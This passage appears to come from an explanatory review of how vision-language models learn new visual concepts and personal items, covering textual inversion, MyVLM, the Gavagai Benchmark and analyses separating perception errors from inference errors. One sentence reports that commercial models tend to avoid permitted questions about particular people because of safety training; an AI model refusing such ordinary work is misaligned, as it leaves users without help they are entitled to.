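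When the other species shared only a phylum (a group as broad as the molluscs), GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.975 and Gemini 4 Argon 0.926. When they came from the same genus, the scores fell to 0.757 and 0.762. So current models still have trouble with close relatives, but balanced accuracy doesn't show whether they apply the name too broadly or too narrowly. The test also gives the model negative examples and has no human comparison. It doesn't show whether these models would still call a badly deformed dax a dax.

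### Teaching a model one particular thing

Outside the laboratory, users are more likely to want a model to learn what their own dog or mug looks like than to learn a made-up name such as "dax" for an unfamiliar object. Researchers call teaching a model a user's own items personalisation, and some methods require separate training for each new item.

Textual inversion does this for models that draw pictures from text. Such a model first turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, left the model's weights unchanged and searched for the list that would make a new word, S*, stand for the user's item. They began with the list for a rough description, such as "cat", and used three to five pictures with captions such as "A photo of S*". The procedure adds random noise to a picture, lets the model predict the noise with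 the help of the caption, and adjusts the list v to make the prediction better:

v* = arg min_v E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y))‖²

Here ε is the noise, z_t is the encoded picture with noise at level t, c(y) is the encoded caption, which depends on v, and ε_θ is the model's prediction. E is the average over pictures, captions and noise. Learning one item took about two hours.

The model could then draw S* on a beach or in an oil painting, so it could both produce the item and combine it with other concepts. It was weaker at reproducing precise shapes, and it failed to place two learned items side by side. Lists that stayed close to those of existing words were easier to combine with other words but produced less faithful pictures of the item.

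In *MyVLM* (2024), Alaluf, Richardson and colleagues did something similar for models that answer in text. They found that the model's own vision encoder didn't distinguish an item well enough from similar ones, so they added a separate recogniser for each item. When the recogniser detects its item, the system adds a learned list of numbers to the image features, which leads the language model to use the item's name. Much as in the dax problem, determining where the name applies is separate from producing the name.

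LLaVA included the name in 96.0% of its captions for new pictures of the item when the researchers had trained the list on four pictures, and in 88.9% when they had trained it on one. BLIP-2, an older model, included the name in 87.1% of captions with four training pictures and 75.4% with one.

These percentages count only the pictures that show the item. False alarms matter as much, and methods that work from one picture can produce many. *Ego* (2026) reports that in one test an earlier method, RAP, recognised 98.2% of the pictures that showed the item, but only 63.4% of the pictures it accepted actually showed it. The paper's own method recognised slightly fewer, 94.8%, but 86.0% of the pictures it accepted showed the item.

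How often a model gives a new name to the wrong object depends on how closely that object resembles the right one. In examples chosen by Alaluf and colleagues, GPT-4V saw one picture of a cup with its name, then gave the name to a different cup that also had a blue eye design. They suspect that it relied on a verbal description of the cup. *IIR-VLM* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the pictures without the item were more ordinary. GPT-4V correctly rejected 99.2% of them and missed about a fifth of the pictures with the item.

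BISCUIT, which Bao, Cheng and colleagues describe in *Stop Mixing Things Up!* (March 2026), needs no training for each new item. The model receives a single image with a chart of faces and names on the left and a scene on the right, and has to say who is in the scene. The researchers changed some names at random, for example from Caroline to Tom, so that the model couldn't simply recall them. Untrained models often attached the wrong names.

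The researchers trained models for this in two stages. They first added a second stream of visual processing, which works on an edge-only version of the image, and combined its output with the usual features. Then they trained the model to prefer answers with the right names to similar answers with wrong or vague ones. The first stage used about 31,000 examples and the second about 39,000. After both stages, the model could take new names directly from a chart.

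GPT-4o graded the answers out of 100. Averaged over eleven overlapping categories of question, Qwen2.5-VL 7B improved from 61.5 to 72.7, while the same model with MyVLM scored 68.0. Without the edge stream, the rest of the training raised the score to 66.5, so the edges account for a little over half of the gain. The trained model kept 94% of its performance on unrelated tests. GPT-4o scored 87.1 without this training. It was grading its own answers, but it also scored higher than the trained model, 49.5 to 44.0, on an automatic measure that compares the letters of each answer with a reference answer.

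Shi and colleagues used harder near misses, asking models to find the same person, pet or object among five similar-looking candidates. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 79.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 3B 55.4%. Training the Qwen model on such puzzles raised its score to 89.5%, and adding specialised recognition encoders raised it to 91.3%.

Safety training can also lower models' scores on questions about people. *MMPB* (2025), a test of 23 models, found that they perform poorly at visual personalisation in general, and that commercial models tend to avoid questions about particular people because of this training.

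### Is recognising an individual forming a concept?

Most of these successes concern one particular mug, pet or person. If a concept is a way of sorting images, "pictures of this mug" counts as one, but learning it is a different problem from learning what a dax is. A learner has to find out which differences between objects matter for being a dax, whereas for a particular mug it knows from the start that it only has to judge whether the object is the same one. To do that, it needs to know how a mug's appearance varies with angle, light and surroundings, which it can learn from other mugs. Shi and colleagues relied on this, since none of the individuals in their test had appeared in the training.

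The two problems can also require opposite answers. A neighbour's retriever is a dog, but it isn't the user's dog. A model that has learned to distinguish strictly between individuals may also reject true matches, as seems to have happened with the model that Shi and colleagues trained. On MyVLM's test pictures, their model recognised the item in 87.4% of the cases where it was present, about ten percentage points less than MyVLM. Textual inversion has the opposite weakness. As Gal and colleagues point out, its drawings may differ from the original, so the new word behaves more like a name for a kind of mug than for one mug.

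The same uncertainty affects the dax ratings. Tür and colleagues introduced each object to the models with "Let's call the object in this image" and the invented name. That name could refer to a kind of thing or only to that one object. A mug that has lost its handle is still the same mug, so a model that treated "dax" as the name of an individual would have good reason to keep applying it to altered versions of the object after people had stopped. Showing two identical objects in one picture and asking how many daxes there are could help show which reading a model used.

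## Working out which features define the concept

A model that describes a dax as cat-shaped, knitted and striped has identified all its attributes, but it still can't determine whether a striped wooden dog is a dax. That depends on which attributes are relevant, meaning that an object must have them to be a dax. The ratings of altered daxes could not test whether a model had identified the relevant attributes, because nobody had decided which attributes the invented names depended on.

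Ogata and colleagues decided what defines each concept in the Gavagai Benchmark, which they published in November 2026. Half of the benchmark uses artificial pictures with a known defining attribute, and the other half uses photographs of newly described species. In both halves, the model sees one positive example and a few negative ones, then classifies a new picture.

### The same picture with three different answers

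The artificial pictures show animals that vary in shape (eight kinds, such as horse and pig), texture (five, such as sheep's wool and snake scales) and pattern (five, such as tiger stripes and leopard spots). An image generator gave each animal a new surface, and the researchers kept the 1,103 of 1,600 pictures that passed human checks. They also varied pose, background and colour so that none of these would reveal the answer.

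Suppose the positive example is a woolly horse with tiger stripes. The researchers would use this picture in three problems, where the concept is "horse-shaped", "woolly" or "tiger-striped", and change only the negatives:

| Defining attribute | A negative that settles the matter alone | Two negatives that the model must combine |
|---|---|---|
| horse shape | woolly pig with stripes | woolly pig with spots; scaly pig with stripes |
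| wool | scaly horse with stripes | scaly horse with spots; scaly pig with stripes |
| stripes | woolly horse with spots | scaly horse with spots; woolly pig with spots |

If a model knows that a single attribute defines the concept, it can solve the first problem from the woolly, striped pig. The pig has wool and stripes but isn't an instance, so the defining attribute must be the horse shape. In the last column's pair, the woolly pig rules out only wool and the striped pig rules out only stripes, so the model needs both pigs.

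The eight new pictures that follow are also the same in all three problems. Two match the woolly horse only in shape, two only in texture, two only in pattern, and two in none of these. A model therefore can't do well by always assuming that the same attribute defines the concept. If it recognized every attribute correctly but always chose shape, its balanced accuracy would be 0.556, hardly better than the 0.5 it would get by always answering "no". There are 1,809 such problems, with between one and five negatives each.

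### Scores with a hint

In the main test, the prompt included the hint that the animals differ in shape, texture and pattern, and that exactly one of these defines the concept. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two commercial models, the largest model in each of three open families, and two of the three vision encoders. The encoders received no prompt and used the similarity rule that compares a new picture with the good and bad examples.

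| System | Overall | Shape decides | Texture decides | Pattern decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.904 | 0.962 | 0.929 | 0.820 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.886 | 0.938 | 0.907 | 0.812 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.671 | 0.762 | 0.665 | 0.586 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.659 | 0.782 | 0.684 | 0.509 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.617 | 0.719 | 0.560 | 0.571 |
| SigLIP (encoder) | 0.615 | 0.703 | 0.603 | 0.539 |
| DINOv2 (encoder) | 0.608 | 0.746 | 0.530 | 0.547 |

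A model with perfect perception would score 0.904 if it found the right attribute in 86% of the problems and chose a wrong one in the rest. So the two commercial models can usually work out from the negatives which attribute matters. Better results may have been possible in late 2026, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents that model as fast and efficient, while *GPT-6 Astra* describes a different model as the company's most capable.

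The open models did much worse. Only three of the 16 that Ogata and colleagues tested scored above the best encoder. None of the 16 scored above 0.58 when given only the positive example or only the negatives.

Every system in the table did best when shape defined the concept, and both commercial models did worst when pattern did. The encoders probably favour shape because their lists of numbers depend more on the kind of animal than on its markings. By contrast, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, an October 2026 study, found that the standard encoders it tested mostly went by texture when it conflicted with shape, and that training with language moved them towards shape. Language can't fully explain the preference for shape, though, because DINOv2 learned from pictures without captions and still has the highest shape score of the encoders in the table.

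The patterns may also be harder to make out. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) re-examined a widely used set of pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, people's agreement about what they saw was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. A model that favours shape on such pictures may therefore simply be using the cue it can recognise. The people who checked the Gavagai pictures confirmed that each pattern was present, but they had a reference picture beside them, so this doesn't show that the patterns are as easy to notice as the shapes.

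### Combining several negatives

Decisive and partial negatives both contain enough information to reach the same answer, but with partial ones the model must combine several pieces of evidence. This made little difference to the commercial models. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.896 with decisive negatives and 0.874 with partial ones, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.906 and 0.902. Scores dropped more for Gemma 4 31B, from 0.711 to 0.621, and for Qwen3-VL 32B, from 0.683 to 0.628.

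Ogata and colleagues conclude that many open models have trouble combining evidence. This fits how scores changed as negatives were added, with one decisive negative bringing most of the improvement at once and partial negatives bringing it more gradually. But the three encoders, which do no elimination, also scored 0.056 to 0.068 lower with partial negatives. A partial negative looks less like the positive example than a decisive one does, so it helps a similarity rule less. An open model with a gap of this size could therefore be judging by similarity. The commercial results are easier to interpret, because a model that scores about 0.9 on both kinds of problem must be combining the negatives in most cases.

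### Without the hint

Without the hint, when the prompt only labelled the examples "positive" and "negative", GPT-6.1 Terra's score fell from 0.886 to 0.714 and Gemini 4 Argon's from 0.904 to 0.748. Ogata and colleagues take this as a sign that even strong models struggle to work out which definitions to consider.

However, the hint also removes the ambiguity that the striped, knitted dax had. Without it, the woolly, striped pig is consistent with "horse", "woolly horse", "striped horse" and "woolly, striped horse". A learner who considered all four equally likely would answer "no" to every picture in the test and score 0.5, despite reasoning correctly from the evidence.

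By that standard, 0.714 is rather good. To score that high, GPT-6.1 Terra must have accepted at least 43% of the true instances, even though the examples alone could not establish that any of them fit the concept. It may favour simple definitions, as people often do, or it may judge partly by similarity, which gives the encoders a score of about 0.61.

In their supplement, Ogata and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop may come from this ambiguity. To find out how much, they split the hint in two. In one version, they told models that a single property determines the label but did not name the candidates. In the other, they named shape, texture and pattern but allowed any combination, so the right answers remained uncertain. In both versions, as in the full hint, they also told models that one hidden rule explained all the labels.

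| Model | Hidden rule only | One property decides | Shape, texture and pattern named | Full hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.590 | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.659 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.631 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.607 | 0.615 | 0.601 | 0.617 |

Naming the attributes helped Qwen3-VL and Gemma even though it didn't tell them which ones define the concept, so part of their difficulty lies in finding the attributes to consider. None of the instructions made much difference to InternVL. Three smaller models scored between 0.50 and 0.59 with every instruction.

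The researchers did not run the split hints on GPT-6.1 Terra or Gemini 4 Argon, whose scores had dropped the most, so it is unknown how much of their drop comes from the models and how much from the question. *TwinICL* (2026) found a similar effect in a different test, where GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered less accurately when they had to infer the task from examples than when the prompt stated it. The examples in such tests can also be interpreted in more than one way.

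People checked the benchmark's generated pictures, but nobody took the test, so there are no human scores to compare with the models' scores. If people who saw only the labels scored about 0.75, the drop would mostly reflect an unclear question. If they scored 0.95, the models would lack some expectation that people have about concepts. Without human scores, the benchmark can't show whether models are worse than people at finding relevant features, or whether people also find patterns harder than shapes.

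### Elimination as a written procedure

Ogata and colleagues also tried to improve the models' answers by splitting the work into hypothesise, eliminate and apply stages. They ran these as a series of separate calls to the same model, without giving it the hint.

In the first stage, the model describes each example, lists up to four aspects in which the examples differ, and proposes up to five rules, such as "the animal is covered in sheep wool". In the second, it answers yes or no to whether each rule is true of each example. A rule earns one point if it is true of the positive example and one point for each negative example it is false of. The rule with the most points wins, and ties go to the earlier rule. In the last stage, the model checks whether the winning rule is true of the new picture.

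| Model | Labels only | Labels only, step by step in one call | Hypothesise, eliminate, apply | Full hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.551 | 0.595 | 0.693 | 0.659 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.605 | 0.625 | 0.658 | 0.671 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.584 | 0.552 | 0.660 | 0.617 |

The procedure beat step-by-step reasoning in all three models and beat the hint in two. It also raised three smaller models to about 0.60, although the hint had not helped them. For Qwen3-VL 32B, it reduced the gap between decisive and partial negatives from 0.055 to 0.023, presumably because the model no longer has to keep track of which rules the negatives have eliminated.

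It doesn't remove the ambiguity, however. If the negative is the woolly, striped pig, the rules "it is a horse" and "it is a striped horse" both earn two points, so the procedure picks whichever the model wrote first. It must therefore succeed partly because models propose simple rules early. It also requires many more calls. An episode with two negatives can need fifteen yes-or-no questions in the second stage alone.

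Writing the rule down also lets it be checked, which matters because a model can reach a right answer from a wrong rule. *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning* (2026) found that a substantial share of models' correct answers in few-shot visual tasks rested on wrong or incomplete rules. The artificial Gavagai problems partly guard against this, because a model that picks the wrong attribute will wrongly accept two of the eight pictures and reject both true instances.

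### When the examples contradict a habit

In the Gavagai problems, none of the three attributes is an obviously better answer. In other tasks, a model already has a strong tendency to use one feature, and the examples have to overcome that tendency.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, made pictures with more than one plausible label. One might show a cat above a clock, and another a photograph of a cat with "clock" written across it. The model first sees five solved examples that all follow one rule, such as naming the upper object, and then chooses a name for the test picture from a list of sixteen. The examples never include the objects in the test picture, so the model can only carry over the rule.

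Four open models, the largest of them Gemma 4 12B, took this test. When the instructions stated the rule in words, all four followed the rules about position and written text at least 96% of the time. The examples were far less effective. Gemma 4 E4B named the lower object 95% of the time, whether the examples favoured the lower object or the upper one. Qwen3.5 9B answered according to the written word in 12% of cases without examples, and in 2.5% after five examples in which the written word was always right.

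The models often failed to apply one rule they could usually state, and they rarely identified some others. When Gavrikov and colleagues asked them to explain the examples, the models stated the written-word rule in 74% to 100% of their explanations, but no model followed it in more than 40% of its answers. For some other rules, such as choosing the object in the background, the models named the right feature in at most 5% of explanations and tended to offer something vaguer, such as choosing the most prominent object.

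The models were fairly small and had to answer with a single letter and no intermediate reasoning, so larger models that reason first might do better. The request for an explanation also revealed that a rule existed. The 54,122 people who judged the same pictures didn't see the examples, so the study doesn't show how readily people would have picked up the rules.

A conspicuous feature can determine a model's answer even when the question asks about a different one. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on colour words printed in a different colour, such as "RED" in blue ink. Qwen2-VL 7B, a model from 2024, gave the right ink colour 60% of the time when asked for it directly, but only 31% of the time when the prompt also told it to ignore the written word. Other wordings produced scores between 24%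 and 97%, so a single prompt is a poor test of which features a model can use.

The vision encoder CLIP had the same difficulty. When a picture showed a colour word in ink of a different colour, CLIP matched it to the right ink colour about 20% of the time, but this rose to about 78% when the researchers scrambled the letters into nonsense. CLIP could detect the ink colour, but a readable colour word usually outweighed it.

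Stronger models succeed in some individual cases and fail in others. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) describes an inspection task in which GPT-5.4 saw one normal and one abnormal sequence from a factory process. The model correctly worked out that colour determined where each piece should go, and spotted a red piece entering the blue area. In another task, the examples taught a variant of a rule from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but Claude Opus 4.6 applied the standard rule.

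*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, a study from October 2026, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. But its questions specify the feature to report, such as the number of an animal's legs or the colour of a shape, so the examples can help a model look more carefully without having to show it which feature matters.

### Newly described species

The second half of the Gavagai Benchmark uses 297 newly described species, 285 animals and 12 fungi. It has 1,480 episodes, and the prompt contains no hint. The researchers left out species that look identical to their relatives and blacked out the backgrounds.

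At the widest of the five levels of relatedness, the other species are in the same phylum as the new one but in different classes. The table compares the two commercial models with an open one and BioCLIP 2, an encoder trained on pictures of organisms.

| Closest group shared with the other species | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemma 4 12B | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phylum | 0.975 | 0.926 | 0.971 | 0.826 |
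| class | 0.955 | 0.944 | 0.964 | 0.920 |
| order | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.846 | 0.763 |
| family | 0.791 | 0.804 | 0.791 | 0.730 |
| genus | 0.757 | 0.762 | 0.734 | 0.682 |

The high scores at the top don't require a concept of the new species. In one episode, the positive example is a frog and the negatives are a loach, a turtle and an anglerfish. A model that classifies the example as a frog will accept every picture of the new species and reject the animals from other classes. It has matched the example to one of its existing categories, as Xu and Tenenbaum's students did with "fep". Only the episodes with close relatives require the model to distinguish the new species from ones it may already recognize.

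The best vision-language models beat BioCLIP 2, and Ogata and colleagues infer that reasoning about the examples matters for real species too. Gemma 4 12B's results make that less certain. It scored only 0.610 on the artificial problems, even with the hint, but averaged 0.861 on the species, almost the same as GPT-6.1 Terra's 0.862. Either it rules out definitions much better in photographs than in artificial pictures, or the species test depends more on recognising animals. Scores did rise as the researchers added negatives, especially when these were closer relatives, but more negatives also give a similarity rule more to compare with.

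The model may already have seen a species that is new to science. TrustList's *GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), a page in a software directory, lists the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, as 1 June 2026. Many of the articles that describe these species, and their photographs, could therefore have been in that data. Ogata and colleagues think the species' names are unlikely to be in the data, but the test doesn't use the names. Even without the articles, a model may have seen similar animals labelled as a related species.

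The researchers' argument for novelty is stronger at the genus level. The features that separate a new species from its relatives often have no established name, and a model may never have learned to detect them. If it hasn't, the concept is new to it in the most demanding sense, but the model will fail the test. A model that passes must already have been able to detect some difference between the species, and it used one picture and three negatives to identify that difference as the relevant one.

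For these photographs, the researchers adapted their staged procedure to use close-ups of body parts instead of verbal rules. In one episode, the procedure correctly picked out a barbel, a whisker-like growth near a fish's mouth, that the negative examples lacked. It raised Qwen3-VL 32B's average score slightly, from 0.854 to 0.865, but the model's score on species of the same genus rose only from 0.722 to 0.723.

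## Errors of seeing and errors of inference

A perception error is a failure to register what is in an image. An inference error is a failure to work out the right rule from what was registered, or to apply that rule to a new image. Better elimination barely helped Qwen3-VL 32B tell apart species of the same genus, perhaps because the model did not register the small differences between them and so could not reason about them.

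A wrong answer alone rarely shows which kind of error occurred. Suppose a dax is anything striped. A model is shown a striped, knitted cat labelled as a dax and a spotted, knitted cat labelled as not a dax, and is told that a single attribute determines what counts as a dax. It then says that a striped wooden dog is not a dax. It may have mistaken the dog's stripes for wood grain. It may have mistaken the second cat's spots for stripes, so that the two cats looked alike and it had to guess. Or it may have seen all three animals correctly and wrongly inferred that a dax must be a cat.

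An error of seeing and an error of inference can together produce a right answer. A model that thinks daxes are knitted things, and mistakes the wooden dog for a knitted one, will correctly call it a dax. Asking the model for an explanation doesn't settle which errors it made, because models can state a rule and then not follow it, as Gavrikov and colleagues found with written words. Researchers therefore correct one part of the work, leave the rest to the model, and measure how much the score rises.

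### Supplying the truth

Ogata and colleagues tested seeing and inference separately in 16 open models, using the artificial pictures of the Gavagai Benchmark and the full hint. They first showed each model single pictures and had it pick the shape, texture and pattern from lists. Then they reran all 1,809 problems with text in place of the pictures.

In one version, the text gave the attributes that the model itself had picked, mistakes included. In another, it gave the true attributes of every picture, so the model only had to find the rule and apply it. In the easiest version, it gave the rule itself and the true attributes of the new picture, which left only the application. Two differences between these scores measure the cost of each kind of error:

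inference gap = score with the true rule − score with the true attributes

perception gap = score with the true attributes − score with the model's own readings

The two scores in the inference gap both come from correct text, so the difference measures how much the score drops when the model has to find the rule. In the perception gap, the model has to find the rule both times, and only the accuracy of the text changes. The scores are again balanced accuracy.

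| Model | Pictures | Own readings | True attributes | True rule | Inference gap | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.617 | 0.681 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.041 | 0.278 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.563 | 0.572 | 0.610 | 1.000 | 0.390 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.671 | 0.719 | 0.849 | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.129 |

For InternVL3.5 38B, the inference gap is 1.000 − 0.959 = 0.041 and the perception gap is 0.959 − 0.681 = 0.278. When given the correct attributes, the model finds the right rule nearly every time. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the inference gap is 1.000 − 0.610 = 0.390 and the perception gap is 0.610 − 0.572 = 0.038. This model does little better than guessing even when it is given the correct attributes and doesn't have to identify them from images.

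On the pictures, InternVL3.5 38B falls 0.383 short of a perfect score. The two gaps account for 0.319 of this, and the remaining 0.064 is the difference between its score when working from the pictures and its score when working from its own readings of them.

Qwen3-VL 8B is the more typical case. The inference gap was the larger of the two for 12 of the 16 models, and ten models scored below 0.7 even when given the true attributes. Yet 13 of the 16 scored 1.000 when given the rule. Most of these models lack the ability to infer a rule from labelled examples.

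The results with pictures didn't show whether open models did worse with partial negatives because they can't combine evidence or because they judge by visual similarity. The text versions help answer this because they give the true attributes, with no pictures to compare, and the drop was larger. Gemma 4 31B fell from 0.954 with decisive negatives to 0.717 with partial ones, and Qwen3-VL 32B fell from 0.872 to 0.658. InternVL3.5 38B fell much less, from 0.993 to 0.915.

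### When the order of correction matters

A model can have a small perception gap and still see poorly. Qwen3-VL 8B named the right shape in 99% of single pictures but the right texture in only 81% and the right pattern in 77%. Correcting these mistakes raised its score by 0.038 because it was also poor at drawing inferences from correct attributes.

Ogata and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry in their supplement. They measure the inference gap assuming perfect perception, but they measure the perception gap with the model's own inference. They therefore made a second comparison, starting from the model's own readings and correcting one ability at a time. To correct inference, they passed the readings to a simple program that eliminates rules without error and guesses when the readings don't determine a single answer.

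For Gemma 4 31B, this reverses the verdict. Its two gaps suggest that inference costs it slightly more than perception does. But from its starting score of 0.719, the true attributes raise it to 0.849, and perfect elimination raises it only to 0.793. The reason becomes clear when each correction follows the other, up to a perfect score:

| Order of correction | Gain from correcting perception | Gain from correcting inference |
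|---|---|---|
| Perception, then inference | 0.130 | 0.151 |
| Inference, then perception | 0.207 | 0.074 |

The gains add up to 0.281 in both orders, but the later correction always looks more important. This is because correcting the attributes helps less while the reasoning is still bad, and vice versa. There is no single correct way to divide such a loss between the two errors.

The second comparison doesn't change which obstacle is larger for the other two models in the table. Perfect elimination adds only 0.037 to InternVL3.5 38B's score but 0.213 to Qwen3-VL 8B's. Qwen3-VL 8B's misreadings would still lower its score by 0.215 if its inference were perfect, more than five times its perception gap. Across the 16 models, the second comparison changes the larger obstacle for three, each time from inference to perception. Perception is then the larger obstacle for seven models and inference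 for nine.

Replacing pictures with text may also change more than the researchers intended. Gemma 4 12B scored 0.610 with the pictures but 0.553 with the true attributes in text, so it did worse with correct information in a different form. For 679 questions, InternVL3.5 38B read every attribute of every picture correctly when it saw the pictures one at a time. It scored 0.617 on these questions when answering from the pictures, the same as on the whole test. If misreading single pictures were its main problem, it should have done very well on them.

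Those 679 questions are under 5% of the total and may not be typical. But the result suggests that the model loses information, such as which animal had which pattern, when it handles several pictures together. Ogata and colleagues warn that the attributes a model reports for a single picture may not be the ones it uses when it classifies directly. A perception gap of 0.278 may thus include errors that occur after the model has looked at each picture.

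Because of the cost, the researchers did not run any of these text versions on GPT-6.1 Terra or Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unknown which kind of error accounts for the tenth or so of balanced accuracy that these two models still lose with the hint. Faulty elimination is probably not the main cause, since partial negatives hardly lowered their scores, but nobody has measured this.

### Describing each picture before reasoning

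Most tests don't come with a list of true attributes. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that doesn't need one. In the ordinary run, a model received all the pictures of a problem at once. In the two-stage run, it first described each picture in words without seeing the others, then received the descriptions along with the original pictures and tried to solve the problem.

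The study used three tests in which a model has to learn a rule from a few examples. Mini-ARC shows small coloured grids before and after a change, and the model has to make the same change to a new grid. Bongard-LOGO shows line drawings that fit a concept and others that don't, and the model classifies new drawings. ACRE shows which groups of objects make a panel light up. For a new group, the model has to answer that the panel would light up, that it would stay dark, or that the examples don't give enough information to tell.

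| Test | Model | Ordinary run | With its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

Both models were already old when the study appeared in December 2025. On ACRE, Wang and colleagues also gave LLaVA-1.5 descriptions written by GPT-4o, and its score rose to 82.5%. GPT-4o scored 93% on its own, so better descriptions closed most of the gap between LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o.

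The researchers also read the models' reasoning on 50 problems from Mini-ARC, 50 from ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO, and assigned every failure to the earliest step that went wrong. They attribute about 80% of failures to perception. In the ordinary runs alone, perception errors account for 39 of 44 failures on Mini-ARC and 32 of 38 on each of the other two tests.

Counting only the earliest error makes perception look more important, much as the order of correction did for Gemma 4 31B. If a model misreads a grid and would have missed the rule anyway, the failure counts as a perception error. The two-stage runs suggest this happened fairly often. With descriptions, GPT-4o's perception errors on Bongard-LOGO fell from 32 to 13, but its failures to find the rule rose from 5 to 12. On Mini-ARC, perception errors fell from 39 to 24, and failures to find the rule rose from 4 to 9.

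A more basic objection to the method is that the prompts for the descriptions may have identified the relevant features for the model as well as helping it to see them. Finding the relevant features is a large part of learning a concept. The prompts told the model to attend to things that people naturally notice, such as objects and their colours and shapes, and the rules in these tests depend on those things.

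Wang and colleagues answer that the descriptions can't contain the rule. The model describes each picture separately, so it can't compare the examples to find what they have in common, and the prompt is the same for every problem in a test. They argue that any improvement must therefore come from better perception. If anything, the descriptions could make the rule slightly harder to find, because they give the model more information to search through.

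This answer shows that the prompt doesn't reveal the solution to any particular problem, but a prompt that lists the right kinds of feature can still make the rule easier to find by leaving fewer rules to consider. Ogata and colleagues measured a similar effect when they named shape, texture and pattern, which raised two models' scores on the same pictures. To find out how much of the improvement on Mini-ARC or Bongard-LOGO comes from this effect, researchers could list the same features in the ordinary run and leave out the descriptions.

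Another approach is to have a stronger model help with either seeing or reasoning, and compare how many failures each kind of help fixes. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the questions a model had answered wrongly and gave it a description of the picture written by a stronger model that had not seen the question. The share of failures this fixed measures how much the model could gain from seeing better. They then had the stronger model answer using the weaker model's own description. The share fixed this way measures how much the weaker model could gain from reasoning better. A failure can count towards both shares, so the researchers don't have to decide which error came first.

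They applied this to four models and 17 tests, and the results depended on the model as much as on the test. On MME, a broad test of vision-language models, two Qwen models would have gained more from better reasoning than from better perception, Llama 4 Scout would have gained about equally from each, and Gemma 3 27B would have gained much more from better perception. A figure such as 80% therefore describes the models and problems in one study and may be quite different for a newer model on the same problems.

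Yang and colleagues also checked whether descriptions keep what a model has seen. When the four models answered from their own descriptions instead of the pictures, their accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points on average. This is reassuring for ordinary test questions but less so for new concepts, because a model that hasn't yet learned which details matter may leave out the crucial one. A description of a new fish might mention its colour and fins but not the slight curve of its jaw that distinguishes it from its relatives.

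### How well current models see

Three tests from autumn 2026 give a better idea of what the strongest models can see. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions, some with pictures. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used visual questions that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asked about things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show. All three tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

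| Questions by | Number of questions | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | 544 | 96.8% on one try | 90.8%, on a quarter of the questions |
| Su and colleagues | 2,876 | 65.6% in at least one of three tries | three people solved every question |
| Guo and colleagues | 522 | 53.6% on one try | 93.1% |

The same model looks almost perfect in one row and poor in another, partly because the researchers chose their questions differently. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several models from the first half of 2026 had got wrong at least once. Most of the 18 models came out later, and the best five scored 96% to 98% on a single try. Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already mastered. Both studies selected questions for their difficulty to models, so the scores don't estimate how often a model misreads an everyday photograph.

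An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam to visual perception, and a second judge attributed 72%. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A majority of visual errors was to be expected, since 316 of the 544 questions include a picture. The 73% also combines all 18 models, and the four lowest-ranked models produced about half of the wrong answers. It is therefore weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, the highest scorer, which answered wrongly only about 2% of the time.

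Consistency matters more for learning from examples, because one decision can depend on several pictures, and misreading one of them can lead a model to reject the right rule. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into sets of four close variants and counted how often a model got all four right in four tries each. The best five models did this on 86% of the sets on average. On the purely visual sets, the figure was 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 71% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Gemini 4 Argon. The last two are the models that took the Gavagai test, so occasional misreadings could well explain some of their errors there.

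More reasoning did little to prevent such misreadings. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its share of fully correct sets fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics and symbol manipulation but by only 3 points in vision. The exam hardly tests concept formation, since only four of its 136 sets ask a model to find a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. On those four, more reasoning raised the share of fully correct sets by an average of 18 points across the 18 models, which fits the idea that longer reasoning helps inference more than it helps seeing.

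On HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra solved 90% of the questions about shapes but only 27.5% of those about counting, even though it needed just one correct answer in three tries to solve a question. No other model did better at counting. If these results carry over to simpler pictures, a model should learn more easily that a dax is shaped like an hourglass than that it has eleven spikes.

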